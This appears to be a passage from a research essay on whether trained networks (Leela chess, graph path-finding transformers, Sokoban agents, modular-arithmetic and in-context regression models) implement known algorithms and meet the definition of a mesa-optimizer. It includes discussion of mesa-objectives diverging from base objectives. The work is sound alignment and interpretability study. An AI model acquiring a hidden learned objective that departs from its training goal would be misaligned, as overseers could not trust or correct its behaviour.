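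The network still showed signs of look-ahead in forgotten puzzles. The third move's square affected the probability of the right first move, the same weight in L12H12 mattered, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network often lost the right move very late. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, that move was still its first choice just before the final layer's MLP.

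Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was responsible. To test this, they changed the activations after layer 13 so that the network placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

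The training objective did not cause the forgetting. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games, but the network also applies it in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

The researchers conclude that the network computes the right solution by looking ahead and then overrides it. Their evidence comes largely from the same kinds of patching, ablation and probing results that the pattern account can partly explain. The forgotten puzzles could equally be cases where one set of learned rules favors a sacrifice and another outweighs it. Either way, the network adds up evidence from different sources and has no final step that ensures it plays the best line it has found.

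The network also has a value output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A program that ran the network on both positions and compared the values would therefore almost always have picked the right move of the two. The policy output does not reliably reproduce even this one-move search in a single pass.

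### Testing chess networks on unfamiliar rules

Changing the rules or the starting position is another way to separate look-ahead from tactical patterns. A search program can adapt as soon as it has the new rules, whereas patterns learned from ordinary games may no longer apply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports on a different transformer, trained to imitate chess moves. It made legal and often sensible moves in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted only partly to Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and Horde, which gives one side a large number of pawns. Search-based programs played these variants better. The gap was much smaller against players on the chess site Lichess, where the transformer played Chess960 almost as well as standard chess. These results rule out recall of familiar positions, but they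 suggest that the network's strategy depends partly on patterns specific to ordinary chess.

A similar test for Leela could use helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. The pieces move as usual, but the opponent's best reply is the one that helps the attack. If Leela has a general mechanism for following moves to their consequences, it should learn helpmates from relatively few examples. Quick learning alone would not prove that Leela has this mechanism, because knowing how pieces move and what checkmate looks like would also help a network that relies on patterns. The test would be fairer if it included a network that has this knowledge but shows no sign of look-ahead.

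## What it takes for a network to match a known algorithm

A chess network can choose the same move by looking ahead or by recognizing a pattern, so the move alone does not show which it did. The same problem affects any claim that a network does or does not run a textbook algorithm. A match can mean that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs, compute the same intermediate results, or have the same causal links between steps. A network can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

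### Three standards of comparison

Computer scientists call two programs extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes this standard as too coarse to identify an algorithm. Its example is the minimum spanning tree, the lowest-weight set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph. A fast algorithm and a program that tries every possible set of edges give the same answer but work in different ways.

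Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measured how much this standard can miss. They wrote six procedures that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into 100 transformers with different designs and weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Comparing the transformers' activations was enough to tell the procedures apart. The comparison also showed that two procedures can be partly alike. On a scale where 1 means the comparison finds no difference, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 within their group and 0.01 against the counting procedures.

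The second standard concerns intermediate results. For breadth-first search, these are the groups of nodes it reaches in each round. A network meets this standard if a probe can recover the same groups in the same order from its activations, even if the network does not use them.

Testing the third standard requires interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. A researcher writes the suspected algorithm as a set of variables that cause one another, changes one of them, and makes the corresponding change in the network. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value v(x) from the input x, and then an output f(x, v(x)). The researcher takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and runs the algorithm on the first with the intermediate value from the second, which gives

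f(x₁, v(x₂)).

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the algorithm on two inputs and replaces an intermediate value in the first run with its value from the second. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, patching its version of that value from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, the two outputs should be the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which they are, so a match by this standard can be partial.

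In path merging, the intermediate values are each node's set of reachable nodes. In the eight-node graph from the first section, B's set contains the goal E. In a second graph, the edge H→E replaces D→E, so F's set contains E instead. If a researcher copies the sets of B and F from the second graph into the first, the algorithm returns F, even though the listed edges still lead to E through B. A network that relies on these sets should also switch its answer from B to F. The experiments on path merging did not include this test.

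### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition shows how two procedures can agree in their outputs and differ inside. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 gives 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 in place of 12. They found that it converts each number into a rotation and combines the two rotations. The network's score for a possible answer c is approximately

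Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113.

Each term is largest when c is the correct answer. The network uses five values of k, called frequencies. Their waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

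Zhong and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and reported that some networks learn another, which they called the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, describe the difference. Both methods place the two numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, whereas the Pizza takes the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour dial, with angles measured clockwise from 12, two sums that both equal 3 look like this:

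| Intermediate result | 7 + 8 | 0 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: sum of the angles | 90° | 90° |
| Pizza: direction of the midpoint | 225° | 45° |
| Pizza: distance of the midpoint from the centre | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on that line, so later computation can recover the sum from it. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction, so the network needs other frequencies to cover those cases.

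Both methods give 3 for 0 + 3 and 7 + 8 (mod 12), but the Clock's intermediate result depends only on the sum, while the Pizza's also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Copying the intermediate result for 0 + 3 into the run for 7 + 8 could therefore also distinguish them. This should change nothing in a Clock network. In a Pizza network, the answer should still be 3, but normally with a lower score, because the midpoint of 0 and 3 is closer to the centre than that of 7 and 8.

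However, it is doubtful that trained networks use both methods. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of each. In both kinds, the inputs to the neurons just after attention formed a disc of midpoints, and two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of their variation. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The disagreement is about what attention passes to the MLP. The finding does not refute the formula that Nanda and colleagues found, because Nanda's group measured the combined rotation after the MLP, which can compute that rotation from a midpoint.

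*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both methods are versions of the same algorithm. It relates this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and only one number is in both sets. In the networks, each frequency favours a group of numbers around the correct answer, and adding the scores singles out the answer. The paper compares the variants to versions of breadth-first search that store their nodes in a queue or a linked list. Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes.

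### Path merging in the literature on parallel computing

Path merging looks new next to breadth-first search or A*, but its ideal form is a standard parallel method. Write a graph as a table M with one row and one column per node. The entry M(v, u) is 1 if u is v itself or one edge away from it, and 0 otherwise. Row v then lists the nodes that v's set contains before any merges. To square the table, set

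M²(v, w) = 1 if some node u has M(v, u) = 1 and M(u, w) = 1,

and 0 otherwise. Row v of M² combines the rows of all the nodes listed in row v of M, which is exactly what one full merge does. Squaring the result gives M⁴, then M⁸, and so on. This method, repeated squaring of a reachability matrix, finds every connection in a graph in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the longest distance. The doubling formula given earlier for path merging describes the same computation one row at a time.

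The trained networks take a shortcut, since each position copies from one node at the edge of its set. This resembles pointer jumping, a parallel method for linked lists and trees in which every node stores a pointer to another node. In each round, all nodes update their pointers at once:

next(v) ← next(next(v)).

On the nine-node chain from the section on path merging, node 1 first points to node 2. It points to node 3 after one round, node 5 after two and node 9 after three. These are also the farthest nodes in its set after each merge.

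The networks don't fully match either pointer jumping or repeated squaring. In pointer jumping, each node has a single pointer, but the nodes in these graphs can have several outgoing edges, and each position collects a set of nodes. Repeated squaring combines every set it can reach, while the networks copy only one, often not the largest. They also have two ways of finding a set to copy. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that some attention operations find a set that overlaps with the current one, and others find a node one step beyond it.

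Whether a trained network matches a textbook algorithm depends on which textbook one consults. Repeated squaring and pointer jumping are standard in parallel computing, but most textbook chapters on search in AI leave them out. A reader who knows only those chapters will find path merging unfamiliar, whereas a specialist in parallel algorithms will recognize the idea and notice how irregularly the networks apply it. The principle is therefore a textbook one, although the details of how the trained networks apply it match no textbook algorithm.

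No general rule determines how much irregularity to allow. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can capture when two programs express the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. For 21 and 6, the first takes two divisions and the second four subtractions. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, even though the steps differ and one is slower.

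Small changes to an algorithm can also add up. Quicksort orders a list by choosing one element and separating the smaller elements from the larger ones. Some versions choose the median of three elements, and using five or seven would be a minor change. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort. Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Path merging belongs with repeated squaring when the purpose is to estimate how far a network can search in a given number of layers, but the irregular merges also matter when predicting which graphs a particular network will get wrong.

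### Shortest paths from distances between edges

A small transformer that finds shortest paths is further from any standard method. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They report that the network found a shortest path in 99.42 per cent of test cases, all on graphs absent from its training data. They found no evidence that it used traditional dynamic programming, which builds long paths from solutions for shorter ones.

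The first layer seems to place every edge in an abstract space, where edges that are close in the graph tend to be close together. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the goal. The researchers based their own algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, on these observations.

The algorithm first builds the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node and two nodes are joined if the original edges shared an endpoint. Let A be the matrix that records which nodes of the line graph are joined, and let D be the diagonal matrix that records how many connections each has. The coordinates of the edges come from the eigenvectors of

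D^(−1/2) (D − A) D^(−1/2)

that belong to its smallest nonzero eigenvalues. These eigenvectors vary as little as possible between connected nodes, so edges that share an endpoint tend to get similar coordinates. At each step, the algorithm takes the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the goal.

A ring of six nodes, numbered in order, makes this concrete. Its first two coordinates place the six edges evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the start is node 1 and the goal is node 3, the distances are:

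| Edge at the start | Distance to edge 2–3 | Distance to edge 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 1–6 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

Edge 1–2 is closest, so the path goes to node 2. From there, edge 2–3 reaches the goal, so its distance is zero and the path is complete. The algorithm keeps no list of explored nodes and never backtracks. Its distances only approximate path lengths, so on some graphs the closest edge belongs to a longer route.

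Spectral Line Navigation found shortest paths in 99.32 per cent of the test cases. One coordinate per edge was enough for about 80 per cent of the graphs, and the researchers used more for the rest. The algorithm would probably do worse with a fixed number of coordinates.

The two accuracy figures measure how often the network and the algorithm each find a true shortest path, not how often they agree with each other. Together, the figures imply that both are right in at least 98.74 per cent of cases. Breadth-first search is always right, so it and the network both find a shortest path in 99.42 per cent of cases. Outputs alone therefore give no reason to prefer the spectral account.

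The evidence from intermediate results is better. In the network with four attention heads, distances between the edges' internal representations correlated at 0.92 with the spectral distances. The researchers did not alter these representations to see whether the path changed, so the third standard remains untested. They did make one successful prediction based on the account, which implies that the vector at each position needs more entries than the graph has edges. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges. Networks with vectors of length 64 or more learned the task, while one with length 32 failed. The smaller network succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges but failed when the limit was 35. This supports the account, although any method that stores each edge separately might have a similar limit.

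Even this procedure resembles earlier work on graphs, which used the eigenvectors of a similar matrix to find short paths but assigned positions to nodes instead of edges. Cohen and colleagues believe they are the first to use the line graph in this way.

### Why training may produce such procedures

The two-layer network in *Spectral Journey* almost has to use something other than an edge-by-edge search, because its graphs can contain paths of up to nine edges. It first learned paths of a single edge, and then its accuracy improved on all longer paths together. This pattern fits a method that compares positions directly, since a method that extended its reach one edge at a time would probably have become accurate on the shorter paths first.

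The limit on depth also favours parallel algorithms more generally. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* compares transformers with a standard model of parallel computing in which many machines, each with little memory, work in rounds and exchange messages after each one. If each machine's memory is small enough, a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any procedure that takes R rounds. Conversely, the machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. A procedure that takes few rounds is therefore a natural candidate for a network with few layers.

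The constructions described earlier need only logarithmically many layers to find connected nodes. The paper shows that transformers of moderate width cannot do much better, assuming a widely accepted conjecture that distinguishing one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes takes at least on the order of log N rounds. The paper also cites a result by Liu and colleagues (2022) that transformers with logarithmic depth can simulate finite-state automata, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state.

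The automaton shows why even a step-by-step process can sometimes run in parallel. Each symbol has a table listing the new state for every possible old state. Two neighbouring tables can be combined without knowing the starting state, giving one table that covers both symbols. Combining all pairs at once turns 16 tables into 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so four rounds replace 16 steps. Repeated squaring combines paths in the same way.

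Training sometimes finds solutions of this kind. In one of the paper's experiments, transformers had to follow a chain of references through a sequence of letters. Each hop goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the current letter and takes the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to "b", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c". The paper proves that k hops need only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Trained networks managed up to 4 hops with four layers, 8 with five, and 16 with six, and 16 was the most included in training. Their attention patterns also corresponded closely to the intermediate positions in the proof's construction. Every letter refers back to at most one position, so this task is closer to pure pointer jumping than path merging is.

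A transformer also takes no extra time to compute reachable sets for irrelevant nodes, because it updates every position in every layer anyway. On a computer that performs one operation at a time, building the reachable set of every node would waste effort. For a graph of 41 nodes, the simplest way to square the table takes 41³ = 68,921 checks per round, whereas breadth-first search checks each edge only once in the whole search. Standard training penalizes wrong answers but not unnecessary computation.

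Networks of other designs can do different operations with little computation. The kernels in the Sokoban networks connect only neighbouring squares, which favours routes that grow outward from boxes and targets. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that, to follow k references in a row, a recurrent network that reads the sequence letter by letter needs either at least k layers or, for fixed k, a width that grows almost in proportion to the length of the sequence.

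Training also allows approximation, because it reduces the average error over many examples. By that measure, a procedure that fails on one graph in 200 may be almost as good as a perfect one. The network in *Spectral Journey* made its mistakes mostly on graphs with several routes of nearly the same length, where approximate distances are least reliable. Textbook algorithms usually come with a proof that they work on every input, and textbook writers choose them partly because people can understand and implement them, but training selects for neither property.

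These reasons make parallel and approximate procedures likely, but they are not enough to predict which one a network will learn or whether that procedure will be reliable.

### Missed and false matches

A researcher who tests a network for a known algorithm can overlook a different method that the network uses to find paths. Suppose the researcher tests for breadth-first search by checking whether the nodes reached from the start extend one edge further with each layer. A network that uses path merging can double its reach with each layer, so it fails the test. The test also examines only what the network has computed about the start, while much of the work takes place at the positions of other nodes. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network relies on memorized answers or shortcuts instead of computing paths.

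Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication missed a match with a known algorithm. They found that the networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the use of a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. With the form suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to reduce multiplication to addition.

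The network multiplies using discrete logarithms, which are exponents in modular arithmetic. With 7 as the modulus, every nonzero number is a power of 3. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. The network was using a known method, but its frequencies made sense only after the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent.

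A signal that merely spreads can easily lead to the opposite error. If a typical graph neural network marks the start node, traces of the mark will spread along the edges, reaching B and F after one layer, C and G after two, D and H after three, and E after four. A probe could recover the order in which breadth-first search visits the nodes, possibly even in a network with random weights. But the network has not chosen which node to visit next, because the mark reaches B and F at the same time. The mark's arrival at E also doesn't show which branch it came through, unless the network records that separately, as breadth-first search does.

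A researcher can test whether the network depends on the wave by erasing the wave at C. If the network depends on it, the network should no longer find E and should change its answer, but if it gets its answer some other way, it should still answer B.

Interventions can produce false matches too, especially when an automated method searches for the direction in the activations to change. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the network, so it cannot affect the output. An intervention can still make it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb.

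Suppose an extra neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the direction that controls the verb is −½ for singular and +½ for plural. A researcher treats the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable and copies its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. The sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron, and the copy splits this difference equally between the two directions, adding 1 to each. The verb direction moves from −½ to +½, so the model writes "are". The intervention itself created the link between gender and the verb. Sutter and colleagues also found such false features in real models, on a grammar task and on two-digit addition.

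In a path-finding network, a wave that the network doesn't use could be the equivalent of the gender neuron. If the activations also contained a direction that controls the next step, a search for the best intervention might combine the wave with that direction, making the wave appear to guide the path.

The more freely a method can relate activations to variables, the greater the risk of a spurious match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this relation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Using only simple relations reduces this risk, and so does repeating the analysis on an untrained network as a control. The evidence for path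 merging passed this control.

Comparison with an untrained network does not rule out parasite features, because such features rely on directions that exist in a trained network. The researcher also has to check that the trained network's ordinary computation connects the two directions. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could follow the weights from one path channel to the next, which is stronger evidence than a successful intervention alone.

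## Whether these mechanisms fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer

A trained network that matches no textbook algorithm can still be a mesa-optimizer, because the definition doesn't require a particular algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has produced. Training uses the base objective to select between networks. Only a network that is itself an optimizer has a mesa-objective, which it uses to select between its own possible outputs.

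An optimizer looks for the x in a set X that maximizes U(x). The definition has four conditions: there are alternatives (X), the system searches through them, an objective (U) ranks them, and the system represents that objective explicitly. A network could name the right next node without having any U, so good results alone do not satisfy the definition.

Each condition can be read strictly or leniently. The strict reading requires the network to form at least two complete candidates, score each of them, and use the scores to decide what to keep. It also requires the scoring function to be an identifiable part of the network. The lenient reading allows candidates to be fragments of plans and scores to be pass or fail, and it requires only that some quantity inside the network represents the goal and steers the choice.

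### Alternatives and the search through them

At a fork in a graph, path merging clearly has alternatives, since the current node has two or more successors and the network has to pick one. It is less clear that the network searches. Almost all of its computation goes into building each node's set of reachable nodes, and it builds nearly the same sets whatever the goal is. It chooses between successors only when it uses those sets. Ye and colleagues describe the version their networks learned as equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes share an edge, and few people would call that a search.

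NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, use a broader definition. They describe search, at its most general, as narrowing a large space of candidates to one that meets some criterion, and they allow that much of this process may happen without reference to the target. Path merging fits this description, but so does an image classifier, which narrows a vast range of possible images down to one label. They note that this does not seem to be the kind of optimization that worries alignment researchers. Path merging is closer to search than a classifier is, because its intermediate results record where each option leads.

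Climbing from the goal to the root of a tree leaves no alternatives to search through, because each node has only one parent. The method that Brinkmann and colleagues found for distant goals comes closer to search, because the network uses only the partial paths that connect with the path from the goal.

The case for both alternatives and search is strongest in the Sokoban networks, which extend competing routes for the same box and eliminate all but one. Bush and colleagues had only qualitative evidence that their agent evaluates plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues later traced kernels that provide a mechanism for this evaluation.

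Nobody has yet shown that Leela, the chess network, compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues suggest one might call search. Cruz's later experiments on positions with two plausible lines left the question open.

### Whether a yes-or-no test counts as an objective

If path merging has an objective, it is the test at the end, which checks whether a successor's set contains the goal. The network that Ma and Sojoudi constructed includes a simple version of this test. One attention head computes a number F_v for every successor v of the current node, and

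F_v > 0 exactly when dist(v, g) ≤ r,

where g is the goal, dist(v, g) is the length of the shortest path from v to g, and r is how far the sets reach. Other heads provide similar yes-or-no information about whether v is a successor at all and whether the search has already visited it. The sign of F_v settles whether the goal is within reach, and its size adds nothing to that answer.

This test, which a successor either passes or fails, is formally an objective with two values, although one could object that "scoring high" implies degrees. If U(x) = 1 for options that pass and U(x) = 0 for the rest, every option that passes maximizes U. A program that tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock is searching, even though it learns only whether each code works. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, treats a filter that accepts some options and rejects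 others as the most basic kind of selection. Such a filter has limited power because it runs only once.

A yes-or-no test can be highly selective. NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring selection in bits, with N bits for finding a solution among 2ᴺ candidates. If one plan in 1,048,576 passes a test, finding it takes 20 bits. The yes-or-no form of the test in path merging is therefore not a good reason to deny that path merging has an objective. A better reason to doubt that it optimizes is that the test is applied only once, after a long computation that the goal has hardly influenced, and selects only among the successors of one node. At a fork with two branches, that is a single bit of selection.

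Graded scores do not guarantee an objective either, because they may measure something else. For example, the tree network's short look-ahead rule scores the current node's children without regard to which node is the goal. Leela's value output, which estimates who will win, shares the main body of the network with the policy output, which chooses moves. But nobody has shown that the policy applies such estimates to the positions it could reach, and the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected suggest that it does not do so reliably.

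The disputed case is the network trained to play Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in its path channels resemble a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from walls help determine which routes the network keeps. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that agentic mesa-optimizers therefore exist.

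They also describe how the activations differ from a Q function. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a route of 13 squares should score about 0.6 points less than one of 7 squares. The activations include no such penalty, and short routes usually win only because they connect first. The competition also favours some directions over others, which breaks ties between equally good routes.

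The network does have a separate output that estimates future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, it measures the length of an existing plan, and nothing suggests that the network uses this estimate to choose between plans.

The Sokoban network therefore uses numbers to choose between options, as it would use an objective, but these numbers apply to directions on single squares, and they reflect which route connected first as well as which route is better. They count as an objective on the lenient reading but not on the strict one.

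### Goals in the input and goals in the weights

In the graph tasks, the goal node is part of the input and changes with every problem. One could therefore argue that the network has no objective of its own. On this view, the network doesn't have the goal of reaching that node, just as a calculator adding 7 and 8 doesn't have the goal of reaching 15.

We can write the objective as U(x, g), where x is a possible next step and g is the goal in the input. The input supplies g, but training determines U, the rule for how g affects the choice. The first section described a network that learned to find routes to the last node on the list. It receives the same g as a network that learned to find routes to the named goal, but it has a different U, so its mesa-objective is wrong even though every input states the right goal.

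A network that takes its goal from the input can therefore still have a mesa-objective in its weights. However, finding g in the activations is not enough to identify the mesa-objective. The tree network represents g as a separate variable, but not the rule for using g, which consists of how the attention heads match edges to the goal and to the nodes above it.

The same division applies to Sokoban. The board shows where the targets are, and some of the network's channels track them. The goal of putting boxes on targets comes from the weights rather than the board, in the kernels that start routes next to targets.

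The chess model Leela's input does not include the rule that checkmate wins, so any objective Leela has must come from its weights. Jenner and colleagues studied a version trained on an earlier model's search results, so the base objective for its policy was to match those results rather than to win. If the policy chose moves by whether they lead to a win, its mesa-objective would differ from its base objective, though harmlessly.

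NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search cannot have its target built in, because the same machinery has to work for many targets, including the subgoals it creates when it breaks down a problem. A*, for example, takes the destination as an input. By this argument, the graph networks' ability to handle any goal node makes them more like a search algorithm, although a lookup table covering every pair of nodes would have the same ability.

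In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals that a language model takes from its prompt. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct prompts with two to four programming subtasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome, and had it write code for them in order. They identified 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next subtask. When they added this output to a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the model gave a fitting description in about 90 per cent of cases, even when the output came from three tokens before the code for the subtask began. Copying the heads' output from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the same operation in C++ in up to 96 per cent of cases.

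The model therefore represents the subtask explicitly, and the representation affects what it writes. But the model does not seem to maintain the goal by itself. A transformer can pass information to a later token only through attention, which uses up a layer each time, so it cannot carry a state forward over a long stretch of code. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task description and compares it with the code so far to determine what remains. This is supported by an experiment in which they changed what the 122 heads read from the task description while the model was partway through a subtask, and the model switched to a different subtask.

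These experiments also show why explicit representation is not enough to make a system an optimizer. A model can represent an instruction and carry it out without comparing ways of doing so.

### Results for the four mechanisms

None of the four mechanisms clearly meets every condition on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, path merging and Sokoban plan construction do.

| Mechanism | Alternatives | Search | Objective | Explicit representation | Mesa-optimizer? |
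|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path merging | Yes: the successors of the current node | Strict: no, the goal has little effect until the end. Lenient: yes, the network covers many routes and keeps a branch that works | Strict: no, the test is pass or fail. Lenient: yes | Strict: no, the rule is implicit in the weights. Lenient: yes, the network uses the goal node from the input | Strict: no. Lenient: yes, barely |
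| Backward chaining (the climb alone) | No: each node has one parent | No | No: there is nothing to rank | Only the goal node, from the input | No |
| Sokoban plan construction | Yes: rival routes for a box | Yes: the network extends, erases and selects routes | Strict: no, whole plans have no score. Lenient: yes, stronger activations win | Strict: no, the preference for short routes is implicit. Lenient: yes, targets raise the activation of routes to them | Strict: no. Lenient: yes |
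| Chess look-ahead | Probably, in some tactical positions | Not shown: the lines may not be compared | Not shown: the policy may not score outcomes | Not shown: the value output exists, but the policy may not use it | Undecided |

The conclusion that the graph networks don't fit the definition rests on a fairly detailed account of what they compute. The chess result instead reflects how little researchers know about how Leela combines its evidence, and a better account could strengthen or weaken the case that Leela fits the definition.

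### Networks that run a textbook optimizer

A network can also come close to a textbook optimizer without pursuing any outcome in the world. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case, each element was the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus noise. Every sequence had a new W, so the network could not store W in its weights and had to infer it from earlier elements. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a network adapts to its input without changing its weights.

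A standard way to estimate W is to find the matrix Φ that minimizes the squared prediction error

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖s_{i+1} − Φs_i‖²

over all neighbouring pairs so far. Gradient descent does this by starting with some Φ and repeatedly changing it in the direction that lowers L fastest. Suppose the elements are single numbers, the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and Φ starts at 0. The correct multiplier is 2, so the next element should be 8. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives:

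| Steps | Φ | Error L | Prediction for the next element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |

A simplified attention layer can carry out one such step. If s_t is the latest element and η the step size, the layer adds

η Σᵢ (s_{i+1} − Φs_i)(s_i · s_t)

to the current prediction. The first bracket is the error on an earlier pair, and the second measures how closely that pair's first element matches the latest one. These correspond to the value and the query-key match in attention. For the example, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 8) = 4, which is the prediction after one step.

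Trained one-layer networks of this simplified kind carried out the step almost exactly, and von Oswald and colleagues found the required pattern in the weights. The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. As sequences got longer, these networks' prediction error fell in almost the same way as the error of a related algorithm with one step per layer, and probes predicted the next element better from later layers. Standard transformers with three and seven layers showed similar results.

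Researchers disagree about which optimizer such networks run. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient and needs fewer steps. In the example above, the curvature is 5, and dividing the gradient by 5 takes Φ from 0 to 2 in one step. The paper also cites Shen and colleagues, who deny that real-world language models learn in context by gradient descent.

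Training does not always produce an optimizer that works well, either. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed how a one-layer network learns this kind of task. They found that training produces the optimizer when the data meet certain conditions, but that the optimizer recovers the true distribution of the sequences only under a stronger condition.

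These networks come close to meeting the definition of a mesa-optimizer. The alternatives are the possible values of Φ, the gradient steps move through them, and L is a graded objective. Gradient descent holds only one candidate at a time, but if that disqualified it as a search, the training of most neural networks would not be a search either. Explicit representation of the objective is harder to establish. In the attention layer above, neither L nor Φ appears as a separate quantity. The layer computes the errors on individual pairs and the prediction Φs_t, and the objective is implicit in how it combines them. Even a network that runs a textbook optimizer can therefore fail a strict reading of this condition.

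The networks also optimize only how well an internal model fits the sequence so far. Changing the model's parameters Φ is not an action, and lowering its loss L affects the outside world only by improving the prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore do not count this as agentic behaviour. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that the mechanism came from training, and they describe their result as a toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

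The toy model shows how a learned objective can stop fitting the task. After training, the researchers gave the networks sequences of inputs and labels, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each label depended only on the input before it. The networks fitted all neighbouring pairs, as they had learned to do, including the meaningless pairs of a label and the next input, which made their predictions worse than necessary. Performance improved considerably when the researchers placed a specially trained separator token between the examples.

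### How strict the definition should be

With a strict definition, researchers know what to look for. *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to cover every reasonable case by defining search as a process that generates sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing an action. It concludes that this definition is useless in practice because it doesn't help researchers recognize search in a network. Under a loose enough definition, even a thermostat searches, since it has the options of turning the heat up or down.

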